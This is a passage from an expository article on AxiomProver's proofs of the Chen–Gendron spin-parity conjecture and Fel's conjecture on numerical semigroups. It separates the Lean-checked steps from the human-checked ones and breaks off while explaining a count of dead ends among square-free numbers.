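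Some projects kept the simpler format. In Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, a repository of AxiomProver's output, each of six conjectures had its own statement file and a one-line request to read the file and "formalize" the conjecture. The six are numbers 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The system may have failed on the missing ones, but it is equally possible that somebody settled them in another way or that nobody gave them to the system. In *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*, Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026) write that AxiomProver "autonomously produced and formalized" their theorems from natural-language statements, which again suggests that the statements came first and the system supplied the proofs.

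By the autumn the system was also improving on results that people gave it. Granville (2026), in *A Sum Formula for Finite Subspaces in Function Fields*, describes how researchers at Axiom first used AxiomProver to translate one of his proofs into Lean. AxiomProver then sharpened, on its own, some inequalities in an earlier draft of the paper for four polynomials whose sum is zero. The current version has the sharper inequality for any number of polynomials. The repository for this work, Axiom Math's *Granville*, has separate problem and solution files for the translation and the sharpening, so a reader can tell which task led to which output.

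Axiom's descriptions have become more specific as well. In its list of publications for September to December, Axiom Math credits several proofs to its mathematicians and only the formalization to AxiomProver. Two entries are qualified with "assuming existing literature", another is conditional on two stated results, and one describes weeks of collaboration between people and AI. Axiom Math's later repository on Aumann's agreement theorem (a result about when rational people can disagree) separates the system's inputs and outputs from a final version that people cleaned up. A similar record of the first phase of the Chen–Gendron work would resolve most of the questions about it.

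## The Chen–Gendron proof and the part of it checked in Lean

### From flat surfaces to a count of pairs

Geometers sort k-differentials into families according to the orders of their zeros and poles. A family can have several disconnected pieces, and one of the few known ways to tell them apart is the spin parity, which is even or odd and constant on each piece. Geometers define it using a larger surface that covers the original k times and on which the k-differential becomes the kth power of an ordinary differential. The spin parity is the parity of the dimension of a certain space of functions on this covering surface. When k is odd, it is hard to compute even if the original surface is a sphere (genus zero) or a torus (genus one), because the covering surface can have many more holes. Chen and Gendron (2021), in *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*,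 studied a sphere with three zeros or poles. In the main case, they found a basis for the space in which each function corresponds to a triple of whole numbers, so the number of triples is the dimension. A change of variables turns the triples into the pairs (b₁, b₂) of the conjecture.

The other cases build on this one. Chen and Gendron split a zero into two, showed how the parities add up, and worked up to any number of zeros and poles. They settled the case of the torus with two such points outright, but their general theorems for genus zero and genus one depended on the parity of the count.

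Write m for (k − 1)/2 and N_k(n) for the number of pairs that the conjecture counts. Both b₁ and b₂ lie between 1 and m, their sum is at least m + 1, and b₂ leaves the same remainder as n·b₁ on division by k. For odd k ≥ 3, with n and n + 1 both coprime to k (sharing no factor with it), the conjecture is

$$N_k(n) \equiv \left\lfloor \frac{k+1}{4} \right\rfloor \pmod 2$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "≡ (mod 2)" means that the two sides have the same parity.

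Chen and Gendron called this an "amusing conjecture in number theory". They could prove it for n = 1, where the count is the number of whole numbers from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. They also noticed that if n·n′ leaves remainder 1 on division by k, then n and n′ give the same count, because swapping b₁ and b₂ turns one problem into the other. This symmetry halved the work of checking the remaining cases up to k = 21, which they did in a table. For k = 19, the count is always odd: 1, 3 or 5, depending on n. Chen had also discussed the conjecture with another mathematician, Dubi Kelmer.

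### The count as a difference of two sums

The proof in the paper by Chen and colleagues starts from a sum that does not appear in the conjecture. For a whole number a, define

$$F_k(a) = \left\lfloor \frac{a+m}{k} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{2a+m}{k} \right\rfloor + \cdots + \left\lfloor \frac{ma+m}{k} \right\rfloor$$

For each i from 1 to m, adding m to ai, dividing by k and rounding down gives the whole number nearest to ai/k. There are no ties, because k is odd. So F_k(a) is the sum of the whole numbers nearest to a/k, 2a/k, …, ma/k.

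Lemma 2.5 of the paper expresses the count through two of these sums:

$$N_k(n) = F_k(n+1) - F_k(n)$$

To see why, fix a value b for b₁. The only candidate for b₂ is the remainder r when n·b is divided by k. It works if r is at most m and b + r is at least m + 1. Otherwise b contributes nothing to the count.

The term for b is nb/k rounded to the nearest whole number in F_k(n), and nb/k + b/k rounded the same way in F_k(n + 1). Since b/k is less than a half, the rounded value either stays the same or goes up by 1. It goes up exactly when nb/k rounds down and adding b/k carries it past the midpoint, which means that the remainder r satisfies r ≤ m and r + b ≥ m + 1. These are the conditions for b to contribute a pair, so F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n) is the number of pairs.

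For k = 5 and n = 1, m is 2. The pair (1, 1) has too small a sum, but (2, 2) meets every condition, so N₅(1) = 1. In F₅(2), 2/5 and 4/5 round to 0 and 1, which add up to 1. In F₅(1), 1/5 and 2/5 both round to 0, so the total is 0. The difference F₅(2) − F₅(1) is therefore 1, which equals N₅(1). The conjecture correctly predicts that this number is odd, since 6/4 rounds down to 1.

For k = 7 and n = 2, m is 3, and the calculation has three rows.

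| b | Remainder of 2b | Does b give a pair? | 2b/7, rounded | 3b/7, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No, 1 + 2 is less than 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | No, 4 is more than 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | No, 6 is more than 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | N₇(2) = 0 | F₇(2) = 2 | F₇(3) = 2 |

Here too the identity holds, with 2 − 2 = 0, and the count is even, as the conjecture predicts.

AxiomProver's Lean proof of Lemma 2.5 never used the condition that n and n + 1 are coprime to k, because the lemma's identity holds without it. If n shares a factor with k, the remainder r can be 0, but then b gives no pair and the rounded value doesn't change either. The conjecture, however, can fail without the condition. For k = 3 and n = 2, where n + 1 is a multiple of k, the count is 0, although the conjectured formula would make it odd.

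### Jacobi symbols and the parity of the sums

The remaining step is to find out whether F_k(a) is even or odd. The paper does this with Jacobi symbols, which grew out of the question of which numbers are squares modulo a prime.

For an odd prime p and an integer a not divisible by p, the Legendre symbol (a/p) is +1 if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as a on division by p, and −1 if none does. Despite the notation, it is not a fraction. The squares 1, 4 and 9 leave remainders 1, 4 and 2 on division by 7, and every other square leaves one of these or 0, so (2/7) = +1 and (3/7) = −1. The Jacobi symbol (a/k) extends the notation to any odd k coprime to a. It is the product of the Legendre symbols for the primes in the factorization of k. For example, (2/15) = (2/3) · (2/5) = (−1) · (−1) = +1, although 2 is not a square modulo 15. So for composite k, a value of +1 does not guarantee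 that a is a square modulo k, but the Jacobi symbol keeps most of the Legendre symbol's useful rules.

By one of these rules, the symbol (2/k) is +1 if k leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and −1 if the remainder is 3 or 5. The right-hand side of the conjecture follows the same pattern. As k runs through 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, the value of (k + 1)/4 rounded down is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, which is odd exactly when (2/k) = −1. The conjecture can therefore be restated as (−1)^(N_k(n)) = (2/k).

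Chen and Gendron had come close to the right-hand side of this link. To state their geometric theorems, they divided the prime factors of k into two classes, those with remainder 1 or 7 modulo 8 and those with 3 or 5. They noted that the number of factors in the second class, counted with repetition, has the same parity as (k + 1)/4 rounded down, which is the rule for (2/k) stated without the symbol. They did not have a way to get from the count of pairs to the same quantity.

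Two classical lemmas supply it. Both calculate (a/k) by going through the multiples a, 2a, …, ma:

- **Eisenstein's lemma** (for odd a): round each of the fractions a/k, 2a/k, …, ma/k down and add the results. Call the total S. Then (a/k) is +1 if S is even and −1 if S is odd.
- **The Gauss–Schering lemma** (for odd or even a): count how many of the multiples leave a remainder greater than m on division by k. Call the number M. Then (a/k) is +1 if M is even and −1 if M is odd.

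For k = 7 and a = 3, the fractions 3/7, 6/7 and 9/7 round down to 0, 0 and 1, so S = 1. The remainders are 3, 6 and 2, of which only 6 is greater than 3, so M = 1. Both lemmas correctly give (3/7) = −1.

Rounding to the nearest whole number is the same as rounding down and then adding 1 if the remainder is in the upper half. Summed over all the fractions, this gives

$$F_k(a) = S + M$$

If a is odd and coprime to k, both lemmas apply. S and M determine the same symbol, so they have the same parity, and F_k(a) is even.

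If a is even, Eisenstein's lemma does not apply to a directly, but it applies to a + k, which is odd. The symbol doesn't change, because a and a + k leave the same remainder on division by k. Each rounded-down fraction grows by exactly i, so the total grows from S to S + (1 + 2 + … + m). This new total must have the same parity as M, and F_k(a) must therefore have the same parity as

$$1 + 2 + \dots + m = \frac{m(m+1)}{2} = \frac{k^2-1}{8}$$

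Checking the four possible remainders of k modulo 8 shows that this number is odd for remainders 3 and 5 and even for 1 and 7, so it has the same parity as (k + 1)/4 rounded down. Lemma 2.4 of the paper combines the two cases and states that, for a coprime to k, F_k(a) is even if a is odd and has the conjectured parity if a is even.

The conjecture now follows because N_k(n) is the difference between F_k(n + 1) and F_k(n). The sum F_k is even for whichever of n and n + 1 is odd. For the other, it has the same parity as (k + 1)/4 rounded down, so the difference has that parity too. This step requires both n and n + 1 to be coprime to k, because it applies Lemma 2.4 to each. For a composite example, take k = 15 and n = 7, which give F₁₅(8) = 16 and F₁₅(7) = 12. The difference is 4, matching the count in Chen and Gendron's table, and it has the same parity as 16/4 = 4.

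The result gives geometers an explicit rule for spin parity. Suppose k is odd and a k-differential on a sphere has zeros and poles of orders 2m₁, 2m₂ and so on, with negative numbers for poles. Let dᵢ be the greatest common divisor of mᵢ and k. The spin parity is odd if an odd number of the symbols (2/dᵢ) differ from (2/k), and even otherwise. For example, if k = 5 and the poles have orders 2, 2 and 6, every dᵢ is 1. Since (2/1) is +1 by convention and (2/5) is −1, all three symbols differ from (2/k) and the spin parity is odd. On a torus, the rule has one more term, which depends on the piece of the family that the k-differential belongs to.

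### The origin of each step and how people or Lean checked it

The written proof combines geometry from 2021, number theory from the nineteenth century, and AxiomProver's new argument. Lean checked one step of the proof.

| Step | Origin | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The geometric problem comes down to the parity of N_k(n) | Chen and Gendron | Human readers |
| The link to Jacobi symbols and the reduction to F_k | AxiomProver | Human readers |
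| N_k(n) = F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n) (Lemma 2.5) | AxiomProver | Lean |
| Eisenstein's lemma, the Gauss–Schering lemma and the rule for (2/k) | Classical number theory | Established literature |
| The parity of F_k(a) (Lemma 2.4) | AxiomProver's strategy, in the authors' write-up | Human readers |
| The conjecture follows from the two lemmas | AxiomProver's strategy, in the authors' write-up | Human readers |

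Chen and colleagues credit AxiomProver with the "key reformulation and proof strategy" and say that people wrote the paper without using AI. These statements leave open how much of the detailed argument for Lemma 2.4 was in the system's output.

The Lean theorem is only the equation in Lemma 2.5. It does not involve Jacobi symbols, (k + 1)/4 or parity, so the Chen–Gendron conjecture is not a theorem in the Lean file. wal.sh's *AxiomProver*, a set of notes on a personal website, nevertheless includes the conjecture in a list of four results whose proofs Lean had supposedly verified in full.

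*Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, a more detailed account of the Lean files on the same website, wal.sh, reports that the solution file is 149 lines long. The names of the file's intermediate lemmas suggest that the formal proof follows much the same route as the printed one. One lemma rewrites the count as a sum over i, another turns the difference between the two floor sums into a single sum, and a third replaces the change in each rounded value with an indicator, a term that is 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise. One line then proves the main theorem by rewriting both sides until they match.

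### Why the Lean proof stops at Lemma 2.5

Chen and colleagues left out Lemma 2.4 because formalizing the two classical lemmas behind it would have taken extra work. That is true, but much of the material already existed in Lean. Mathlib's file *Lemmas of Gauss and Eisenstein* contains both lemmas for a prime modulus. The conjecture covers every odd k, so its proof also needs both lemmas for composite numbers. Mathlib's file *The Jacobi Symbol* defines the symbol for composite numbers as above, by multiplying Legendre symbols, and Mathlib also has the rule for (2/k). The missing part was therefore the extension of the two lemmas from primes to composite numbers.

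There is also a way to prove Lemma 2.4 without Jacobi symbols. Let a be coprime to k, and divide each multiple ai by k, which gives a quotient qᵢ and a remainder rᵢ:

$$ai = kq_i + r_i$$

Since k is odd, ai has the same parity as qᵢ + rᵢ. The quotients add up to S. To find the parity of the sum of the remainders, replace every rᵢ greater than m with k − rᵢ. The new numbers all lie between 1 and m. No two of them are equal, because that would force k to divide the sum or difference of two different values of i, and both are too small. The new numbers are therefore 1, 2, …, m in some order. Each replacement changed the parity of one number, since k is odd, and there were M replacements. So the remainders add up to a number with the parity of (1 + 2 + … + m) + M. Putting the pieces together,

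$$a(1+2+\dots+m) \equiv S + (1+2+\dots+m) + M \pmod 2$$

Since F_k(a) = S + M, this rearranges to

$$F_k(a) \equiv (a+1)\,\frac{k^2-1}{8} \pmod 2$$

The right-hand side is even when a is odd, and has the same parity as (k² − 1)/8 when a is even. These two cases make up all of Lemma 2.4, whether k is prime or composite.

Folding the upper remainders back into the lower half is an old trick, and textbooks usually use it to derive Eisenstein's lemma from Gauss's. Mathlib contains the odd case for prime k as an auxiliary lemma, which proves that S and M have the same parity without the Legendre symbol. A Lean proof of the full conjecture would therefore have needed only a modest extension of an existing argument, not the general form of either classical lemma.

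Arguments that are short on paper can be tedious in Lean, where even the claim that the folded remainders are 1 to m in some order takes some care. But AxiomProver could do work on this scale. In the main run on partially regular primes, it proved the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which is at least as demanding as Lemma 2.4, as a step towards its goal. The authors' reason for not asking for the rest of the proof is therefore not evidence that AxiomProver couldn't have completed it.

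The paper presents the link to Jacobi symbols as the main idea, and it may well be how AxiomProver found the proof. In the finished proof, though, the symbols only show that S and M have related parities, which one can also show directly, without them. The floor sum F_k is harder to do without, because it breaks an awkward count into two quantities whose parities are easy to find. Lean checked the identity that introduces this sum, so the formalized part is a substantive step in the proof.

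There is little reason to doubt the unformalized number theory, which takes about a page, uses standard results, and agrees with the direct argument above. The main weakness of the partial formalization is that it gives less evidence about AxiomProver. A complete Lean file would have shown that the system could get from its own idea to the conjecture as stated without people filling a gap. Readers can be sure that the system's Lean proof of the identity is correct, but they have to rely on the paper's account of how the system used the identity.

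Formalizing the geometric theorems would be a large project, because Chen and Gendron's argument uses covering surfaces, spaces of functions on them, and a theory of how k-differentials behave when a surface breaks into pieces. It was reasonable to leave this out of a test of AxiomProver, but the theorems about spin parity therefore still depend on human checking of the 2021 appendix, as well as on the new proof.

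Axiom does not appear to have extended the formalization since February. In May 2026 the description of the AxiomMath/parity-differential repository still listed one task with its problem and solution files, all for Lean 4.26.0, plus a handwritten script that Chen and colleagues used to check small cases. The July revision of the paper also says that only Lemma 2.5 is formalized, and gives the same reason as before.

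## The proof of Fel's conjecture

The Lean proof of Fel's conjecture covers the whole statement. The written proof by Chen and colleagues is only about three pages long, and a newcomer will find the definitions harder than the argument.

### Gaps, syzygies and the numbers K_p

Let d₁, …, d_m be coin values with no common factor above 1, and let S be the numerical semigroup of amounts these coins can make, including 0. Only finitely many positive whole numbers are missing from S. These are called gaps, and G_r is the sum of their rth powers. For coins 3 and 5, the gaps are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so G₀ = 4 (the number of gaps), G₁ = 14 and G₂ = 70.

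The Hilbert series H(z) is the sum of z^s over all payable amounts s. It always has the form

$$H(z) = \frac{Q(z)}{(1-z^{d_1})\cdots(1-z^{d_m})}$$

where Q is a polynomial called the Hilbert numerator. For coins 3 and 5, Q(z) = 1 − z¹⁵.

The exponents are easier to interpret for coins 4, 5 and 6, whose numerator is 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²². The 10 and the 12 come from two coincidences, 4 + 6 = 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 + 4 = 6 + 6, which algebraists call first syzygies. The 22 comes from a second syzygy, which is a relation between the first syzygies. Its term has a plus sign because subtracting for each coincidence separately removes too much where both apply. Larger sets of coins can have more layers of syzygies, with alternating signs.

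Fel studied sums of powers of these exponents. If c_k is the coefficient of z^k in 1 − Q(z), the nth sum is

$$C_n = \sum_k c_k\,k^n$$

This gives 15ⁿ for coins 3 and 5, and 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ for coins 4, 5 and 6.

The formula for C_n is equation 3 of the paper. Definition 1.2, which introduces the same sums through the syzygies, has the opposite sign and would give −15ⁿ for coins 3 and 5. This must be a misprint, because the conjecture would be false with that sign, and the paper's proof and examples all use the sign in equation 3. Fel's *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies* (2020) uses it too. The June 2026 revision still has the misprint, along with a 12 that should be a 4 in the formula for K₃. Lean checks only the Lean files, so a paper about a formally verified theorem can still contain errors like these.

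In 2017 Fel proved that the first few sums do not depend on the gaps. If D is the product of the coin values and there are at least two coins, then C₀ = 1, the sums from C₁ to C_{m−2} are 0, and C_{m−1} is (−1)^m (m − 1)! D. For coins 4, 5 and 6, these values are 1, 0 and −240. The gaps begin to matter at C_m, and Fel defined K_p by taking a standard factor out of the sums from there on:

$$C_{m+p} = (-1)^m D\,\frac{(m+p)!}{p!}\,K_p$$

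For coins 3 and 5, m is 2, D is 15 and C_{2+p} is 15^(p+2), so

$$K_p = \frac{15^{p+1}}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

This gives K₀ = 15/2 = 7.5 and K₁ = 225/6 = 37.5.

### The conjectured formula

Fel's formula uses a sequence of polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on in the coin values. They are easiest to define through a power series:

$$A(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{d_i t}-1}{d_i t} = \sum_{n\ge 0} T_n\,\frac{t^n}{n!}$$

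If u₁, …, u_m are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then T_n is also the average value of (d₁u₁ + … + d_m u_m)ⁿ.

One can write every T_n in terms of the power sums σ_k = d₁^k + … + d_m^k. The first three are T₀ = 1, T₁ = σ₁/2 and T₂ = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12. The notation T_n(σ) refers to this version, and T_n(δ) means the same polynomial with each σ_k replaced by δ_k = (σ_k − 1)/2^k. Fel's conjecture is that, for every numerical semigroup and every p ≥ 0,

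$$K_p = \sum_{r=0}^{p}\binom{p}{r}\,G_r\,T_{p-r}(\sigma) + \frac{2^{p+1}\,T_{p+1}(\delta)}{p+1}$$

For coins 3 and 5, σ₁ = 8 and σ₂ = 34, so δ₁ = 3.5 and δ₂ = 8.25. The right-hand side for p = 0 is

$$G_0 + 2\,T_1(\delta) = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5$$

and for p = 1 it is

$$T_1(\sigma)\,G_0 + G_1 + 2\,T_2(\delta) = 16 + 14 + 7.5 = 37.5$$

Both agree with the values from the exponent 15.

The agreement is more surprising when the numerator is complicated. Coins 5, 6, 8 and 9 leave the gaps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, but their numerator has 17 syzygy degrees, counting repeats. To get K₀ from the definition, one adds and subtracts 17 fourth powers, from 14⁴ to 35⁴, to get 959,040, then divides by 51,840 to get 18.5. Fel's formula gives the same value by adding 5, the number of gaps, to 13.5, which is half of one less than the sum of the coins.

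For any two coins, Q(z) = 1 − z^(d₁d₂), so K₀ is d₁d₂/2. Setting this equal to Fel's formula and solving for G₀ gives (d₁ − 1)(d₂ − 1)/2, the classical formula for the number of gaps.

### The proof

Let Φ(z) be the sum of z^g over all gaps g. Every whole number from 0 upwards is either payable or a gap, so

$$\Phi(z) + H(z) = 1 + z + z^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-z}$$

Let P(z) be the product (1 − z^(d₁))⋯(1 − z^(d_m)), so that Q = P·H. Multiplying the equation by P and rearranging gives

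$$1 - Q(z) = 1 - \frac{P(z)}{1-z} + P(z)\,\Phi(z)$$

The main step is to substitute e^t for z. The series for e^(kt) is the sum of kⁿtⁿ/n!, so a single exponential contains every power of k. After the substitution, the left-hand side therefore contains all the sums C_n, and Φ contains all the gap sums:

$$1-Q(e^t) = \sum_{n\ge0} C_n\frac{t^n}{n!}, \qquad \Phi(e^t) = \sum_{n\ge0} G_n\frac{t^n}{n!}$$

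The multiplication by P has to come before the substitution z = e^t. The fraction 1/(1 − e^t) has no power series in t, because its denominator is zero at t = 0. But P(z)/(1 − z) is a polynomial, since 1 − z divides 1 − z^d, so we can substitute e^t for z.

The terms with P turn into the series for the T_n. Each factor 1 − e^(dt) equals −dt times (e^(dt) − 1)/(dt), so

$$P(e^t) = (-1)^m D\,t^m A(t)$$

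Dividing by 1 − e^t gives

$$\frac{P(e^t)}{1-e^t} = (-1)^{m+1} D\,t^{m-1} B(t), \qquad B(t) = \frac{t}{e^t-1}\,A(t)$$

B explains the δ_k in the conjecture. Adding a coin worth 1 would multiply A by (e^t − 1)/t and raise every σ_k by 1. B is A divided by that factor, so it is the series for the T_n with every σ_k lowered by 1. The powers of 2 in Fel's formula cancel, because dividing each σ_k − 1 by 2^k divides T_{p+1} by 2^(p+1), and the formula multiplies it by the same factor. The last term of the conjecture is therefore T_{p+1}(σ − 1)/(p + 1), where σ − 1 means that every σ_k is lowered by 1.

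Putting everything together,

$$1 - Q(e^t) = 1 + (-1)^m D\left(t^{m-1}B(t) + t^m A(t)\,\Phi(e^t)\right)$$

It remains to compare the coefficients of t^(m+p). On the left, the coefficient is C_{m+p}/(m + p)!, which equals (−1)^m D·K_p/p! by the definition of K_p. On the right, the bracket contributes the coefficient of t^(p+1) in B(t) and the coefficient of t^p in A(t)Φ(e^t). After cancelling (−1)^m D and multiplying by p!, the part from B is T_{p+1}(σ − 1)/(p + 1). The part from the product is

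$$\sum_{r=0}^{p}\frac{p!}{r!\,(p-r)!}\,G_r\,T_{p-r}(\sigma) = \sum_{r=0}^{p}\binom{p}{r}\,G_r\,T_{p-r}(\sigma)$$

These are the two parts of Fel's formula, which completes the proof.

For coins 3 and 5, the series begin A(t) = 1 + 4t + …, B(t) = 1 + 3.5t + 7.5t² + … and Φ(e^t) = 4 + 14t + …. The identity becomes

$$e^{15t} = 1 + 15\left(t + 7.5\,t^2 + 37.5\,t^3 + \cdots\right)$$

and K₀ and K₁ appear as the coefficients 7.5 and 37.5. The coefficients below t^m in the general identity also give Fel's 2017 theorem about the first few sums, with no extra work.

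Fel had started from the same equation for Φ and H, but differentiated it repeatedly at z = 1. The third derivative of z¹⁵ at that point is 15 · 14 · 13, not 15³, so Fel had to convert falling products to powers at every step, and the expressions grew quickly. Fel worked out K₀ to K₃ by successive substitution and K₄ to K₆ with Mathematica, reported "enormous technical difficulties" beyond that, and conjectured the general formula from the pattern. Setting z = e^t gives the powers directly.

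### Why the proof suited Mathlib

The proof hardly uses the fact that S is a semigroup. It needs a finite set of gaps and a list of positive whole numbers, but not the rule that the sum of two payable amounts is payable. Suppose 8 is also counted as a gap, although 3 + 5 = 8, and the coin values are still 3 and 5. The remaining set is not a semigroup, but the identity still holds. The new numerator is 1 − z⁸ + z¹¹ + z¹³ − z¹⁵ − z¹⁶, and both ways of calculating K₀ give 8.5.

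The exponents of Q are interesting because, in semigroup theory, they are degrees of syzygies. Stating the original definition of C_n in Lean would require free resolutions, the algebraic structures that record each layer of relations. Chen and colleagues avoid them by defining C_n through the coefficients of Q. They call this definition "somewhat ad hoc", but it gives the same numbers, because any degrees that cancel in Q also cancel in the original alternating sum.

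The rest of the proof is mostly algebra with formal power series, which Mathlib already supports. In a formal power series, t is only a symbol, so convergence doesn't matter. Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, correctly identifies the method as exponential generating functions, but describes it as a conversion into continuous functions, which the proof does not need. The factor t/(e^t − 1) in B is the generating function of the Bernoulli numbers, which is presumably why the Lean solution imports Mathlib's module on them.

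Chen and colleagues do not give the length of the Lean proof. Axiom Math describes the proof's intermediate lemmas as results about series expansions, products and coefficient extraction, which fits the written argument. The written proof need not match the Lean proof line by line, because the authors used the Lean proof as a reference and streamlined the derivation for human readers.

Harvey's headline is hard to defend, given how short the proof is and how little evidence there is that anyone but Fel had tried. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Timothy Chow suggested that the solution might have required fluency with a broader and deeper range of concepts than AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems, though Chow did not know whether this was true. The written proof gives little support for this suggestion, since it uses geometric series, exponentials and the multiplication of power series, and its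 one real idea is the substitution z = e^t. AxiomProver still had to find a workable approach and complete every step in Lean, starting from a one-line task and a file of definitions.

### The connection with Ramanujan's series

Fel's work on identities of this kind goes back at least to *New Identities for Degrees of Syzygies in Numerical Semigroups* (2009). The polynomials behind the T_n appeared in the 2017 paper, in the study of semigroups whose numerator factors completely, as 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²² factors into (1 − z¹⁰)(1 − z¹²). Two preprints followed in 2020 and were published in 2021 and 2022. In the one that contains the conjecture about K_p, Fel also asks how many of the infinitely many gap sums are independent. Only finitely many are, because a finite list of syzygy degrees determines them all.

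The other preprint, *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups* (Fel, 2020), makes two conjectures about the T_n themselves. The first concerns the polynomial part of the number of ways to pay an amount s with given coins. Fel conjectured that its coefficients can be obtained from the T_n by changing the signs of some of the power sums. The second expresses each odd-numbered T_n in terms of T₁ and the even-numbered ones before it. Its simplest case is T₃/T₁³ = 3T₂/T₁² − 2. For coins 3 and 5, T₁ = 4, T₂ = 113/6 and T₃ = 98, and both sides equal 49/32.

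In *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials*, Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono (2025) proved both conjectures and connected the T_n with a sequence in Ramanujan's "lost notebook".

Each series U_{2n} is a quotient. The denominator is 1 − 3q + 5q³ − 7q⁶ + …, whose coefficients are the odd numbers with alternating signs. The numerator has the same terms, but with each odd number raised to the power 2n + 1. For U₂, the numerator begins 1 − 27q + 125q³ − 343q⁶.

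Ramanujan conjectured that these series are quasimodular forms, which here means that they are combinations of three classical series, E₂, E₄ and E₆. Other mathematicians confirmed this in the early 2000s. Amdeberhan and colleagues combined the U_{2n} with the series θ = 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + … to make a new sequence, whose third member is (3θ⁴ + E₂)/12. Replacing θ² with σ₁ and E₂ with σ₂ turns this into (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12, which is T₂. They proved that a similar dictionary works for every n. The match comes from the hyperbolic sine, which appears in the generating function of Ramanujan's series and also in A(t), since

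$$\frac{e^{xt}-1}{xt} = e^{xt/2}\,\frac{\sinh(xt/2)}{xt/2}$$

Amdeberhan and colleagues attribute their insight into the two conjectures to this connection, although their proofs work directly with generating functions and do not seem to need Ramanujan's series. They left the formula for K_p open as Conjecture 2.2.

Ramanujan's formulas play no part in the proof of that remaining conjecture. Chen and colleagues describe the connection to Ramanujan as historical background and say that their proof will not use the theory. The proof needs only the series A(t), which defines the T_n without reference to Ramanujan. Press accounts that include his formulas in the argument are therefore wrong. The confusion may come from Axiom Math's announcement, whose subtitle mentions "linking syzygies to Ramanujan's identities" and which describes the connection as something the solution offers. Amdeberhan,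 Fel and Ono had made the connection the year before.

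## The proofs about dead ends and partially regular primes

The theorems on dead ends and on partially regular primes are both about how often something occurs. Both proofs use standard tools to count, and each has a Lean version that covers its main theorem.

### Walks and the random model

A dead end is a square-free number N for which none of the ten extensions 10N + d, where d is a digit, is square-free. In *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory Sequences* (2024), Miller, Peng and colleagues studied walks that start from a square-free number and keep appending digits so that every number along the way is square-free. They expect that such a walk can go on for ever, but this was still unproved in February 2026, when Chen and colleagues posted their paper on dead ends. Scott Kominers had shown that similar walks along the Fibonacci numbers are impossible. *On digit-appending walks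 along linear recurrences* (2026) covers many more sequences in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones. It shows that, under a mild condition, no infinite walk along such a sequence can keep the number of digits appended per step below a fixed limit.

The dead end 231546210170694222 comes from Miller and colleagues. A walk that starts at 2 can reach it, because removing any number of digits from the right leaves a square-free number. Each of its ten extensions is a multiple of a perfect square:

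| Appended digit | Square that divides the result |
|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 8 | 2² |
| 6 | 3² |
| 5 | 5² |
| 3 | 7² |
| 1 | 11² |
| 7 | 13² |
| 9 | 17² |
| 2 | 19² |

These are the squares of the eight smallest primes.

To estimate how often walks get stuck, Miller and colleagues used a random model. Each extension is square-free with probability 6/π² (about 0.608, the overall proportion of square-free numbers), independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail is then

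$$(1-0.608)^{10} \approx 8.58\times10^{-5}$$

From this they worked out the chance that every walk from a given square-free number eventually stops. If P_k is the chance that no walk from the number contains more than k numbers, counting the start, then

$$P_{k+1} = \left(1-\rho+\rho P_k\right)^{10}, \qquad \rho = \frac{6}{\pi^2}$$

because each digit must either fail at once or lead to a number with no walk longer than k. The values settle at about 8.595 × 10⁻⁵, barely above the chance of being stuck immediately. In the model, an infinite walk therefore exists from more than 99.99 per cent of square-free starting points.

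Chen and colleagues multiplied the first figure by 0.608, the chance that N is square-free, to predict a density of dead ends among all whole numbers of about 5.218 × 10⁻⁵. The true density is about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹.

The model is much more accurate on another question. For walks that append random digits and stop at the first number that is not square-free, it gives an average length of 2.55 numbers. Miller and colleagues found an average of about 2.71 in experiments with actual square-free numbers. They also knew that the digits were not really independent. In these walks, 9 made up 14.6 per cent of the appended digits and 2 only 5.3 per cent.

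### Counting over sets of digits

The proof first counts numbers whose extensions are square-free, which is easier than counting dead ends directly. For any set S of digits, let C(S) be the proportion of whole numbers n for which n is square-free and so is 10n + d for every digit d in S. When S is empty, C(S) is the proportion of square-free numbers, 0.608.

Start with all the square-free numbers and subtract those with a square-free extension, one digit at a time. A number with two square-free extensions gets subtracted twice, so it has to be added back once, and so on. This is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. A number with j square-free extensions contributes

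$$1-\binom{j}{1}+\binom{j}{2}-\cdots = (1-1)^j$$

which is 0 unless j = 0. Only the dead ends remain. The density is therefore a sum over all 1,024 sets of digits, with a plus sign for sets of even size and a minus sign for sets of odd size:

$$c_{\text{dead}} = \sum_{S}(-1)^{|S|}\,C(S)$$

C(S) can be found by considering each prime separately. For example, if S = {1}, both n and 10n + 1 must be square-free, so neither may be a multiple of 4 or 9. Since 10n + 1 is always odd, the condition for 4 excludes only the remainder 0 when n is divided by 4. The condition for 9 excludes the remainders 0 and 8 when n is divided by 9. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each pair of remainders for 4 and 9 corresponds to exactly one remainder for 36. So 3 · 7 = 21 of the 36 remainders are allowed, and the proportion is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 2/9).

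Each further prime contributes another factor. If ν_p(S) is the number of excluded remainders on division by p², then

$$C(S) = \prod_{p}\left(1-\frac{\nu_p(S)}{p^2}\right)$$

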